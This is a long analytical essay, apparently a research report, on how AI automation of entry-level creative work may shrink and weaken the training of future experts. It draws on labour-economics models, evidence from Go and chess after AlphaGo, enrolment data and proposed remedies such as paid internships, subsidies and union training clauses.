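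Even mathematics depends partly on taste. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in September that anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that very few would teach us anything. Tao (2026) fears that AI is using up the good ones, and compares this to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. A mathematician choosing a worthwhile problem is like a creative director deciding what a campaign should be about. But people learn to choose problems by solving many of them, much as creative directors learn from years of making adverts.

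The comparison with mathematicians also fails in a way that favours creative workers. djbinder observes that professional Go players kept their careers after machines overtook them because people want to watch people compete, whereas nobody needs to prove a theorem again once AI has proved it. Creative work falls somewhere in between. Live theatre is like Go because the audience comes for the actors, while a client who orders a banner ad only wants the banner. But making one banner or book cover doesn't remove the demand for the next, so an illustrator is better placed in that respect than a mathematician whose problem has just been solved.

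### A moving threshold

Studies so far compare today's AI with people who have already learned their trade, but a beginner has to outperform the AI of several years from now.

Suppose a person's skill after t years of practice is

S(t) = 100·(1 − e^(−t/5))

Skill grows quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 18 after one year, 63 after five and 86 after ten, and it never quite reaches 100. A learner becomes worth hiring once their skill passes the automation threshold, which is 50 on the day they start.

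| Threshold | Learner passes it after | Learner's lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 3.5 years | 36 points |
| Rises 2 points a year | about 4.5 years | 16 points |
| Rises 5 points a year | never | 14 points behind |

If the threshold rises 5 points a year, the learner comes closest to it after about seven years, with a skill of 75 against a threshold of 85, and then falls further behind. This learner can catch up only if the threshold rises by no more than about 3.7 points a year. If it rises 2 points a year, the learner gets ahead, but the threshold catches up again after about 25 years, when the learner has almost nothing left to learn.

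Nobody knows the real rate at which the threshold is rising. The share of projects AI can finish on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 percentage points in less than a year, but we can't convert that into years of a designer's practice. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on text-based tasks, made by experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This supports the idea that the threshold keeps rising, at least for writing, though GPT-6 Astra's lower rating on office tasks shows that it doesn't have to rise with every new model.

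Treating skill as a single number is also a simplification. A junior designer may be worse than AI at drawing a logo but better at working out what the client meant by "more premium", so she can still contribute.

The same example could include an art director with 20 years of practice and a skill of 98, which is 48 points above the threshold when the beginner starts. A test comparing her with AI that day would show a huge lead, but the result would be the same whether the threshold then stayed still, rose by 2 points a year or rose by 5. If it rises by 5, the beginner never gets ahead, while the art director stays ahead for almost ten years, possibly until she retires.

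Her lead shows how high the threshold is today. The beginner's prospects also depend on how fast the threshold rises, how quickly the beginner learns and how good they can become. In the next table, the threshold still rises 2 points a year from today, but the beginner changes.

| Learner | Passes the threshold after |
|---|---|
| Starts today | 4.5 years |
| Starts today but takes 40% longer to reach each level | 7.2 years |
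| Starts five years from now | 6.6 years |
| Starts ten years from now | never |
| Starts today but can never get beyond 70 | never |

The slower learner might be a junior who lets AI write the first drafts, or one whose seniors have no time to correct them. The learner who starts in ten years is as talented and learns as fast as the one who starts today, but faces a threshold of 70 on the first day. In this example, anyone who starts more than about eight and a half years from now never gets ahead of AI.

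The learner who stops at 70 matters because tests of the best practitioners leave such people out. Most people who enter the trade do not become one of its best art directors, and many have good careers anyway. If the threshold stayed at 50, this learner would pass it in a little over six years and could work for decades as a solid professional. If it rises by 2 points a year, only the more gifted beginners pass it, and an employer usually can't tell who they are when it hires them.

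## What fewer or worse first jobs do to the later supply of experts

When employers halve their hiring of juniors, the number of good experts in a trade twenty years later will fall by less than half if employers can pick out the most gifted applicants, and by more than half if the juniors they hire learn less. Economists have modelled both effects and have also asked whether people will still want to start such careers.

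### Finding out who is talented

Some talent shows only on the job, so a studio can't judge it from a portfolio. A film company, for example, can't know whether somebody can run a set until it has let them run one. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) analyses markets of this kind, and entertainment is a typical example. Once a person's talent shows, rival firms can see it too.

Suppose a music video by a competent, well-known director is worth $9,000 to a production company, ignoring directors' fees. One newcomer in ten would make videos worth $20,000, and the other nine would make videos worth $5,000. A newcomer's first video is therefore worth $6,500 on average, so trying out a newcomer costs the company $2,500. An excellent newcomer could go on to make ten more videos, each worth $11,000 more than the well-known director's. At one-in-ten odds, that makes the tryout worth $11,000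 on average, over four times its cost.

But the company won't receive that money, because rivals will see the first video and offer the director more until the director's fee uses up the gain. The newcomer would pay 2,500 dollars for the chance but may not have the money, so the company hires the director it knows. Terviö concludes that firms in such trades bid too much for people with a track record and try out too few newcomers, which leaves too many mediocre people in work. This is Becker's problem again, except that the firm pays to discover a skill instead of teaching it.

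*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) describes junior jobs in law and consulting as auditions for partnership. The more tasks juniors do, the more future partners a firm finds. Suppose each brief gives an agency a one-in-ten chance of recognising a talented junior. The agency would spot 88 of every 100 talented juniors after twenty briefs, but only 41 after five. An agency that gives most of its briefs to AI could therefore overlook good people even if it hired as many juniors as before. It would overlook fewer of them if AI took only tasks that reveal little about talent, such as resizing adverts.

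AI could also make tryouts cheaper. If a tryout costs the company 250 dollars on average instead of 2,500, many newcomers could pay for it themselves, or make the video at home and send it in. But the company learns less about a newcomer from a video made largely by AI, just as application letters on freelance platforms became less useful once a language model could write them.

### Juniors who learn from weaker mentors

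A trade can end up with worse experts even if no junior loses a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which everyone is first a junior and then an expert. Each junior works for one expert and later becomes exactly as good as that expert. Each expert needs several juniors and uses machines for whatever machines can do.

Suppose ten juniors find jobs, six with mentors of skill 100 and four with mentors of skill 60. If each becomes as skilled as their mentor, their average skill as experts will be 84. Now suppose the better mentors automate some routine work and hire only four juniors. The other two go to the weaker mentors, who can now find more staff, and the average falls to 76. All ten still have jobs, so payroll records would show no change in junior employment. The loss carries over to later generations, because these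 ten people will train the next juniors.

Juniors in the model know that a better mentor will raise their later income, so they accept lower pay to work for one. But they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill they don't yet have, so their pay can't fall below zero. The best experts already pay nothing and still have more applicants than places. Ide suggests that this is one reason the consultancy McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, though such firms also choose the people they think most able.

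When a machine becomes slightly better than a junior at some task, a top expert compares only what the two produce. The lost training may be worth far more to the junior than the machine's advantage is worth to the expert, but the junior has no money to make a better offer. So in Ide's model, experts sometimes automate more than is good for the economy.

The harm takes a long time to appear. In one of Ide's illustrations, machines are twice as productive as juniors, and new automation cuts the number of juniors each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. Ide's formula gives these results, where each period lasts roughly ten years.

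| Time since the new automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| At once | 68% higher |
| 10 years | 41% higher |
| 20 years | 19% higher |
| 30 years | about the same |
| 40 years | 16% lower |

The numbers are made up to illustrate the pattern, so thirty years is not a forecast. But the pattern shows why a decade of good results after adopting AI would be weak evidence that a trade is still training people well.

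Automation can also have the opposite effect if it lets the best experts take on more work. Suppose the better mentors need four juniors per project instead of six, but AI saves them enough time to run two projects at once. They then employ eight of the ten juniors, and the average skill rises to 92. This only happens if AI saves the experts' own time. A creative director who still has to review every junior's layouts can't run twice as many projects just because software prepares the artwork.

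Ide also finds that automating tasks from which juniors learn nothing does no harm to learning. Resizing is such a task if Lewis is right that three years of it teach nobody about balance. If a mentor with fewer juniors gives each of them more attention, the remaining juniors may learn more.

Nobody has yet tracked where juniors go when AI-using firms don't hire them. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them. The evidence that the first employer matters is better. Oyer found in 2006 that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and remained less productive in research. Arellano-Bover found in Spanish records that people whose first employer was large earned more for years afterwards, probably in part because they learned more there.

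Advertising may be going through a shift like this, since Oakes reports that small independent agencies are growing while the big groups cut staff. But a small agency isn't necessarily a worse place to learn, because a junior there may sit next to the founder, while one at a large group may rarely meet its best people.

### Lower pay now for higher pay later

Ide's result depends on juniors having no money. In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), *Immiserizing Automation*, a trade can lose experts even though everybody can borrow and all markets work perfectly. People in this model choose between a career in which they must be juniors before they can be seniors, such as design, and a job that needs no experience. Wages in the career with a junior stage are

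wJ = min(χ, 1 − α)

wS = α·((1 − α)/wJ)^((1 − α)/α)

Without automation, the junior wage wJ is 1 − α and the senior wage wS is α, where α is the seniors' share of what the trade produces. Once χ, the cost of having a machine do one junior's work, falls below 1 − α, juniors can't charge more than χ. Seniors then earn more because the routine work they depend on has become cheaper.

This example uses a senior share of 0.6 and an interest factor fixed at 1.5, although the interest factor also changes in the full model. At that factor, pay in the second half of a career counts two thirds as much as pay in the first half, so the career is worth wJ + wS/1.5 to someone about to start it.

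| Junior wage | Senior wage | Value of the career at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no automation) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

When the machine is only slightly cheaper than a junior, seniors gain about as much as juniors lose, but a beginner has to wait half a career for the gain, so the career becomes less attractive. It is as attractive as before when the machine costs almost 40% less than juniors used to earn, and more attractive when the machine is cheaper still.

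Suppose someone could instead take an office job that pays 0.48 in each half of their working life. That job is also worth 0.80 at the start, so before automation they don't mind which career they choose. When the value of a design career falls to 0.79, they choose the office job. They then produce 0.96 over their whole career instead of the 1.00 they would have produced as a designer. The economy's long-run output can fall in this way even though the technology has improved.

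Asriyan and colleagues prove that the result is still efficient, in the sense that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. People who are already senior when the machine is introduced do best, because they get the higher senior wage without ever having earned the lower junior one. Output also rises at first, while the trade still has all the seniors who trained before.

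Asriyan and colleagues find that a direct route into senior jobs can make the loss larger if people who skip the junior stage are less productive, because low junior pay then leads more people to skip it. The self-taught animators who arrived in Japanese studios with raw skills and nobody to mentor them may be an example.

To test the model, Asriyan and colleagues combined American census data on workers' industries, occupations and ages from 1970 onwards with another team's ratings of which tasks robots can do. By these ratings, robots could do 21% of the tasks in junior occupations and 6% of those in senior ones. They compared industries with the same overall exposure to robots. Where that exposure was more concentrated among younger workers, employment fell by about another 10% for each standard deviation of concentration. The workforce in those industries also got older on average, and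 individual workers' pay grew faster from year to year.

These results fit the model, but they don't show that young people turned the jobs down. Employment would also fall and the average age rise if factories stopped hiring beginners. The faster pay growth is better evidence that rewards moved to later in people's careers. Even so, robots probably did more good than harm. With cost savings of 30%, the model implies that they raised output, including work at home, by about 2.6%. The gain would have been 3.5% if workers had not cared when they were paid.

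For AI, the American payroll data don't show the fall in junior pay that the model predicts. But a beginner also has to consider the chance of finding a job. If junior designers earn as much as before but a third of graduates never get a first job, design is a less attractive career than it was.

### What students are choosing

If young people expect fewer or worse first jobs, some will study something else. This has probably begun in computing. In autumn 2025, enrolment in American computing programmes fell at every level of study, most steeply among graduate students (14.0%), according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *computer science enrollment is cooling*, while total enrolment in American higher education grew by 1.0%. Both trends continued into spring 2026.

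AI is unlikely to be the only reason for the drop in new computing students, because technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Belgium has seen a similar drop. Universities there blame AI, but experts and students say the causes are more complicated, according to The Brussels Times' *New enrolments for Belgian IT degrees plummet amid student AI fears* (2026).

There is no sign of such a sudden drop in art and design, although the available figures are mostly British and not very precise. *Art and design A-levels at lowest uptake since 2010* (Harris, 2026) reports the subject's share of all entries for A-levels (taken at about 18) and GCSEs (taken at about 16).

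| Art and design as a share of all entries | 2010 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level | 5.4% | – | 4.7% |
| GCSE | 3.5% | 3.35% | 3.41% |

The A-level share is the smallest on record, but the GCSE share rose a little in 2026. School policy is a likely cause of the low A-level share, since official measures of English schools' performance have favoured subjects such as maths and English over the arts since 2010. Most pupils who sat these exams in 2026 had chosen their subjects about two years earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how they see AI now.

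At British universities, enrolment in the creative arts is still falling while vocational subjects grow, according to Times Higher Education's *Humanities enrolments teeter, loan data reveals* (2026). Students may be avoiding creative courses, and universities may be offering fewer places. Times Higher Education's *Cuts to creative courses ‘undermining government’s own strategy’* (2026) reports that the government is cutting funding for creative courses from September 2026 and arts institutions are finding these courses harder to run.

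Chinese universities are closing degrees in translation, photography, illustration and fashion design and steering students towards AI, robotics and semiconductors, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *University programmes are disappearing as new AI-focused courses emerge*. A teenager there who still wants to become an illustrator will find fewer places to study.

A survey comes closer to measuring what students want. Seith (2026), in *How AI is influencing students' university decisions*, reports that AI has influenced the university choices of nearly a quarter of students at international schools, and that school leaders notice more anxiety about "useless degrees". The survey doesn't measure how many gave up on art school. Applications per place in each subject would be more informative, because they would distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of places.

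Creative trades could lose many applicants without hiring fewer people. The agency Dept gets around 350 applications for 25 internships. If applications fell by 14%, it would still have 301. Asriyan and colleagues assume that anyone who wants a junior job can have one at the going wage, so in their model each person who turns away means one fewer expert. At Dept, the damage would depend on who stopped applying, and it could be serious if the most able people left first because they had the best alternatives.

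### A shortage that leads to more automation

A lack of skilled people can itself encourage firms to automate. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which people learn faster when humans have more kinds of tasks left to do. AI takes over some existing tasks but also helps managers create new ones. For example, an agency might use AI to offer small shops their own film adverts, and need juniors to plan and edit them.

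How much beginners learn and how much firms automate can reinforce each other, keeping a trade in one of two conditions. If people learn a lot, skilled workers are plentiful and fairly cheap to hire, so firms leave more tasks to them and beginners have more to learn from. If people learn little, skilled workers are scarce and expensive, so firms automate more and beginners have even less to learn from.

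How fast people improve at work can make a large difference to a trade's average skill. Suppose 5% of the people in a trade leave each year, newcomers with a skill of 1 replace them, and everyone else improves by g% a year. Average skill then settles at 5/(5 − g). It is 2.5 if people improve by 3% a year, 1.25 if they improve by 1%, and 1 if they don't improve at all.

Firms in the model have no reason to prevent the worse outcome. A junior's skill is just as useful to a rival, so no firm considers the benefits of learning when it automates a task. In Ide's model, a junior with enough money could buy a place with a good mentor, but here one junior who offers to work for less can't persuade a firm with hundreds of employees to give a task back to people. Profits are also about the same in both outcomes, so nearly all of the loss falls on workers.

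In the April 2026 version of the paper, cheaper AI speeds up learning in the better condition and slows it in the worse one. In the extreme case, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, AI does all the entry-level work and learning on the job stops.

Afrouzi and colleagues revised these results in slides from the summer of 2026. An economy's long-run outcome now depends on how much skill it starts with, and moving from one condition to the other is slow. While AI is still expensive, a fall in its price mostly creates new tasks, and people learn more. When AI becomes very cheap, automation outweighs the creation of new tasks and workers stop learning. Even a planner who cared about everyone's future consumption would then let the learning stop, because machines do the work so cheaply. Firms automate too much only at intermediate prices.

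Nobody has measured which condition any creative trade is in. The hopeful case depends on AI creating new tasks that beginners can learn from, but there is little evidence of that so far in the job advertisements that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied.

### How well the models fit creative work

Ide assumes that people learn from the expert they work for. This fits agencies, writers' rooms and animation studios better than it fits novelists and illustrators, many of whom learn alone or from small commissions. For them, losing those commissions matters more than the quality of a mentor.

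Ide also assumes that every expert needs more than one junior. If automation reduces that number to one or fewer, the best people can no longer pass their skill on to a larger group, and long-run growth stops. If the number falls below one, some juniors find no expert to work for. An art director who can get every layout from an image generator may already need no junior, so Ide's main results, in which all juniors keep their jobs, could be too optimistic for that director's studio.

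Lifetime income only partly explains why people choose creative careers. Young animators in Japan accepted very low pay because they wanted to draw. People like that won't leave over a difference between 0.80 and 0.79. But those who need help from their parents to live on such pay, and can't get it, may have to leave. A trade could therefore keep enough applicants while losing talented people from poorer families.

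The models also treat human experts as essential. Ide acknowledges that AI may differ from earlier machines because it can store tacit knowledge and apply it on a large scale. AI might then narrow the gap between strong and weak experts, or give beginners examples and guidance they used to get only from a mentor. Its imitations of novelists' styles suggest that it already holds some of this knowledge.

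How much a trade loses from poorer training therefore depends on the automation threshold. In the example of the ten juniors, those the better mentors hire become experts of skill 100, and the rest reach 60. The better mentors hire six juniors in one case and four in the other.

| What AI produces alone | People who outperform AI if six have the better mentors | If four have them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
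| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold is 50, the trade has weaker experts after automation, but all ten are still worth employing. If the threshold is 80, the trade loses a third of the people who can add anything to AI's work. If it is 110, better mentors would not have helped, and these people could earn a living only from clients who want the work because a person made it.

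## Other ways to become an expert, and how first jobs could be kept

Fewer first jobs would do less harm if people could become experts without them. Chess and Go are the best test cases. Machines have beaten the best humans at both games for years, yet people still take them up, train and turn professional.

### Go after AlphaGo

From February 2017, professional Go players could study with Leela, a program similar to DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals between 2015 and 2019 with the moves an AI would have chosen. Before Leela's release, the professionals' moves left them an average of 2.47 percentage points less likely to win than the AI's moves would have. The gap then shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%, mainly because players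 made fewer errors and their worst mistakes were less serious. They had no AI help during these games, so their unaided play had improved.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, dating back to 1950. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016, which is hard to explain without AI. Memorising AI's moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the one AI would have picked, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

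Original moves also came closer in quality to other moves. Before 2016, the first move that made a game different from all earlier games scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on Shin and colleagues' quality index. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points lower.

All of these players were already professionals. Choi and colleagues found that the younger ones gained more, but even a young professional has trained for years. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) suggests that ordinary players get less from a program's evaluation, because acting on it often takes a long series of exact moves that they can't work out. In the discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a commenter argues that the programs are so strong that they are worse partners for playing and reviewing games, and that people use them anyway and lose the exchange with other players.

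Go players must play tournaments without AI, so copying its moves at home helps them only if they learn from it. A junior at an agency can copy AI's work and send it to the client whether or not they learned from it. A Go program is also nearly always right when it marks a move as bad, whereas an AI's assessment of a poster is only an opinion.

Chess played with AI help resembles agency work more closely. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) reviews research by Krakowski and co-authors on contests where players may use chess programs. Once the programs are strong, skill at ordinary chess predicts results less well, and skill at choosing and tuning programs matters more. If copywriting changes in the same way, losing practice at writing headlines would matter less, because employers would need a different skill.

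### Trainees, prizes and audiences

Children still want to become Go professionals. In December 2025, 55 South Korean trainees under 12 competed for two professional places. One winner, nine-year-old Yoo Hajun, broke a record for the youngest professional that had stood for 63 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A New Chapter for Korea Baduk Association*. This was only the third tournament of its kind, so there is probably no count of entrants from before AlphaGo to compare it with. The number of new professionals wouldn't show a loss of interest either, because the organisers decide how many places to offer.

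Chess has become more popular, especially since 2020, and many professionals compete in well-funded tournaments, according to *Chess_db* (2026). People still play even though machines are better at the game. In Go, *Customized Youth Employment Measures Are Urgent* (Koo, 2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against the program KataGo in July 2026, but needed a two-stone head start.

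Spectators pay to watch people compete even though machines play better, and sponsors pay to reach those spectators. Choi and colleagues count more than ten major professional Go tournaments a year in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and put the first prize in one Japanese tournament at about $413,000. This money supports few people. Only two of the 55 children in the Korean tournament won a professional place.

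Some art audiences behave the same way, and many collectors care who painted a picture. But a chess organiser can ban programs and search players for phones, while someone who buys an illustration may have no way to check how the illustrator made it.

Commercial clients sometimes insist on human work, probably largely because they worry about copyright. An art director told Adobe's researchers that her team may use AI for mock-ups but not to generate people in final ads. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) describes steady demand for commercial work whose origin a client can verify. But some clients now make their own social media posts with AI, so the demand for human work seems strongest in expensive commissions, which beginners rarely get.

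A loss of individual style would also hurt artists more than players, because a Go player can win with the same opening as everyone else, while clients have little reason to choose an illustrator whose pictures look like everyone else's. In a survey on chess in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a summary of a feature in MIT Technology Review, describes the same trend in Go openings. The trend in Go may have developed after 2021, when Shin and colleagues' data on novel moves end.

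### Learning without an employer

Many people from other fields are trying to enter creative work. Adobe studied 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training to become creative professionals within two years. It estimates that about twelve million Americans are doing this, roughly three times the number of creative professionals and creative students in the country now. Of the trainees, 93% are switching from jobs in other fields, such as engineering or accounting, and 56% have no formal creative education. Generative AI is extremely or very important to their future creative career, according to 77% of them.

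Adobe sells the tools that these people hope to use, and the study measures their plans, not how many find work. If all twelve million succeeded, there would be about four times as many people in the field. Adobe also reported that American job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. However, the September count came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble and the April count from Revelio Labs, so the change of source could explain the rise.

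Knowing how to use AI tools probably won't be enough to get someone hired. Only 15% of the postings in April asked for AI skills, and the IPA cites research in which 6% of agencies were recruiting for specific AI expertise. Adobe itself warns newcomers not to mistake fluency with AI for the craft.

The large share of career changers suggests that people who already have a salary can more easily afford this route. An accountant can practise in the evenings for years. That is harder for a 22-year-old with rent to pay, particularly if the part-time design work that used to cover it has gone.

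A beginner can also use AI to make a whole animated film or game alone. This lets them practise decisions that a studio wouldn't let them make for years, such as which scenes to cut. The finished work can show employers what they can do, and no employer has to pay for it to be made. But many other people can now make one too, and viewers who get bored leave without telling the beginner what was wrong. The self-taught animators who joined Japanese studios had already shown that posting work online can lead to a job, but many of them still needed a mentor.

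The main expense of such a project is supporting its maker while they work. Suppose a film takes six months of full-time work and its maker needs 1,500 dollars a month to live on. They need 9,000 dollars to finish it, even if the software is free. An unpaid internship presents the same obstacle to somebody without savings.

AI tutoring is much cheaper. Singleton says students at the Brixton Finishing School can use AI to prepare for interviews, improve presentations and get feedback on ideas. Experiments on learning with AI suggest that this works best if the student makes an attempt first. But an AI tutor can't recommend a student to an art director, and an employer has no particular reason to trust its assessment of the student's work.

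Hobby communities used to offer both teaching and company, and AI has already broken up one of them. The site decomp.dev was for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. In October 2026 the site announced that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. AI suits this work because software can check the rebuilt code against the original game, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*.

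A volunteer could once help finish a software project by spending a weekend on a small piece of code. If AI can write that code quickly, the volunteer can still write it for practice, but the project no longer needs it. Other hobby groups may last longer. A life-drawing class, for instance, should survive because nobody goes just to get the drawings.

### What people in the trades propose

Newcomers mostly report obstacles to access. *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* (Foster, 2026) gives the main results of D&AD's early-careers report, which was published on 30 November 2026 and based on a survey of 3,444 students and recent graduates. Of those surveyed, 73% felt prepared to enter the industry, but only 14% were very clear about what a job at a creative agency involves from day to day. The most common barriers were a lack of contacts (54%) and a lack of experience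 (52%).

D&AD also asked 45 people working in the industry, and 64% said AI had significantly changed junior roles where they worked. The report recommends more real briefs, mentoring and paid placements, clearer expectations for entry-level jobs, alternative routes into the trade, and time to learn on the job. These proposals are sensible, but D&AD runs a programme that connects newcomers with employers, so it was likely to recommend more of that.

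For *Starting a creative career has never felt harder* (Hudson, 2026), the careers organisation Creative Lives in Progress asked 25 designers, studio owners, recruiters, educators and other experts, along with three newcomers, what both sides could do. Hudson reports that the design recruiter Represent handled 118 junior roles in 2016 but only 22 in 2026 up to early November. He attributes the wider decline in junior roles to the pandemic, financial instability and AI together. Represent may also have lost business to other recruiters, so its 81% drop is weak evidence of the size of the decline across the industry.

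More contacts would help an individual newcomer get a job. But if an agency has two places and 40 applicants, a mentoring scheme can change who gets the places without adding a third. The other remedies are meant to make employers want more juniors, and they differ in who pays.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who pays | Who may still be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs built around critique | AI has taken the practice | The employer, in seniors' time | People who have no portfolio |
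| Paid internships | Beginners can't afford to work for nothing | The employer | Most applicants, because places are few |
| Pay-back contracts | Juniors leave before the employer recovers its costs | The junior, later on | People who can't risk a debt |
| Public subsidies and levies | Juniors' work no longer covers their training | Taxpayers or larger employers | People who don't meet the rules |
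| Union training clauses | Each firm leaves training to its rivals | Employers, and clients through prices | Freelancers and people outside the agreement |
| A tax on automation or a subsidy for human work | Firms ignore what workers would have learned | Firms that automate, or taxpayers | People whose trade AI has already overtaken |

### Changing the job and paying the beginner

D&AD wants junior roles to centre on critique and cultural awareness. According to The Stable, it aims to redesign the old jobs so that they teach judgement, rather than protect them as they are. Laura Boyle of Publicis describes a similar plan in the IPA's article. The group's research with Kingston University identified three skills to teach: asking AI better questions, giving it the right business context, and deciding when to overrule it.

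This remedy would replace some of the lost practice, but not the income that banner ads used to bring in. A junior who picks one of seven AI drafts adds value only if they can choose better than a senior would in a minute. Until they can, the employer pays for the junior's time and for someone to correct them. Singleton wants managers to spend the time AI saves on coaching, but an agency under pressure from clients may prefer to bill that time or cut its fee.

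Paid internships deal with a different problem, which is that some people's parents can't support them while they get started. Design Bridge and Partners' *The changing reality of entry-level roles* describes The Lucky Way, a four-month internship at the London agency Lucky Generals. It requires no experience, pays the London Living Wage and travel costs, and offers extra support to people from outside the capital. At an illustrative 15 pounds an hour for 35 hours a week, the wages would come to about 9,000 pounds per intern. The agency has to find that money and will probably offer only a few places.

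Some beginners may be unable to take up free events and unpaid placements. D&AD's New Blood Festival, where graduates met employers over two days in the summer of 2026, charged no entry fee, Marcomm News reports. But Creative Edinburgh's *Creative graduates in Edinburgh* points out that people with several jobs, caring duties or visa limits on their work may have no time for networking or unpaid opportunities. Good Nugget, a training company for creative newcomers, offers under-represented people a 16-week programme with real briefs from agencies. People who have to earn a living during those weeks may need a stipend as much as the teaching.

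Creative Access, a charity that helps under-represented people into creative jobs, reports that the people it supports are significantly more likely to progress in their careers, with 65% doing so. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the support works, because people who look for help may already be more determined. A fairer test would give places by lottery and compare applicants who got one with those who did not.

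### Pay-back contracts

With a pay-back contract, the employer pays for training and the junior repays part of the cost later. This addresses Becker's problem because the employer can still recover its money if the junior leaves. In the earlier example, where an AI produces 83% as much as a trained designer, the studio lost 45,000 dollars by taking on a junior. The training took 1.9 years, so at 10% interest the junior would owe about 54,000 dollars when it ended. A designer who earned 100,000 dollars a year and repaid a tenth of it each year would need about eight years to clear the debt.

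The beginner needs no family money at the start but takes on a serious risk. If AI became better than the designer at the work five years after the training ended, the designer would still owe about 25,000 dollars, and the skill they were counting on to repay it would be worth little. The debt could also keep someone in a bad job.

Under a safer contract, the person would pay the studio a share of their income, and nothing when they earn little. The studio would bear more of the risk and would want a larger share from those who do well. People who expect to become stars might refuse to sign, leaving the studio with those who expect to earn less. Contracts like this are therefore easier to write for a skill that takes two years to learn than for one that takes ten.

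Some juniors might stay without a contract. In the 2026 Business Barometer, which the IPA cites, 78% of young people said they would stay longer with an employer who invested in their development. Saying this in a survey is easier than turning down a higher wage from a rival.

### Public money

A subsidy can pay for training that benefits a whole trade but loses money for the firm that provides it. In the banner-ad example, AI lowered the wage a firm could afford to pay a junior designer from 1,800 dollars a month to minus 200. Restoring the old wage would take a subsidy of 2,000 dollars a month, or 24,000 a year.

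The cost per extra job would be higher than the subsidy, because the government would also pay for juniors whom agencies would have hired anyway. If agencies would hire 100 juniors without help and 150 with a subsidy of 24,000 dollars each, the government would spend 3.6 million dollars to create 50 extra jobs, or 72,000 dollars per job. It could save money by subsidising only hires above an agency's usual number, but an agency might then hire fewer juniors for a year to lower that number.

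Britain's Jobs Guarantee fully subsidises wages for a narrower group. From autumn 2026, eligible people aged 18 to 24 who have been on Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months will get six months of paid work at 25 hours a week, or about 650 hours in total, according to the Work Foundation's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*. This should help people without family money, but a graduate who can't find a design job would first have to be out of work for a year and a half. The Work Foundation says the test should be whether the scheme creates additional, good-quality jobs.

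Most British public support specifically for creative careers comes much earlier. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) funds a programme for people aged 11 to 24 in England. According to DCMS's *Evaluation of the Creative Careers Programme* (2026), its core is short events and careers advice, which grew from a week to a month in 2025–26 alongside three pilot schemes. The government aimed to reach over 100,000 students by March 2026, according to a press release. Creative Access' *Thrive Report 2026* (2026) reports that a group of organisations has since won a grant to run the programme for three more years. Teenagers without contacts can learn through the programme that these careers exist. But if agencies continue to hire fewer beginners, it will also increase the number of applicants competing for a shrinking number of jobs.

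The Apprenticeship Levy ought to make rival firms share the cost of training, but IPA members leave most of their levy money unused. Letting agencies spend part of it on wages or on the time seniors spend teaching would address the problem better than another course. But some agencies would use the money for juniors they were going to hire anyway, as they would with a subsidy.

Wage subsidies to employers also miss people who never have an employer, such as an illustrator who starts with small commissions. She needs customers, so a direct grant, or a public body that reserves some of its commissions for newcomers, would reach her.

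### Union clauses and taxes on automation

A union can make rival employers share the cost of training by putting the same rule in all of their contracts. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America won minimum staffing levels for many television writers' rooms. A training clause could reserve some of those places for beginners, since producers can otherwise fill them all with experienced writers.

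As in Friebel and colleagues' model, there should be enough places for beginners to replace the experienced writers who leave. If 5 of every 100 experienced writers leave each year and half of beginners eventually replace them, the trade needs 10 beginners a year for every 100 experienced writers. Producers would bear the cost, or pass it on to streaming services and viewers. They might also move work to countries without the agreement. A clause that keeps an assistant in the room helps people without contacts only if the job is open to applicants nobody in the room knows.

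A tax could reach non-union firms as well. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, firms ignore the learning that is lost when they automate a task. Taxing that automation, or subsidising firms that leave the task to people, would make firms take the loss into account. A tax would make AI more expensive for firms and their customers, while the public would pay for a subsidy.

To set the tax well, the government would need to know which tasks teach people skills. Taxing software that draws the in-between frames of an animation might preserve useful practice, but a tax on software that resizes adverts might mostly preserve drudgery. An agency could also avoid the tax by buying finished pictures from an untaxed company abroad.

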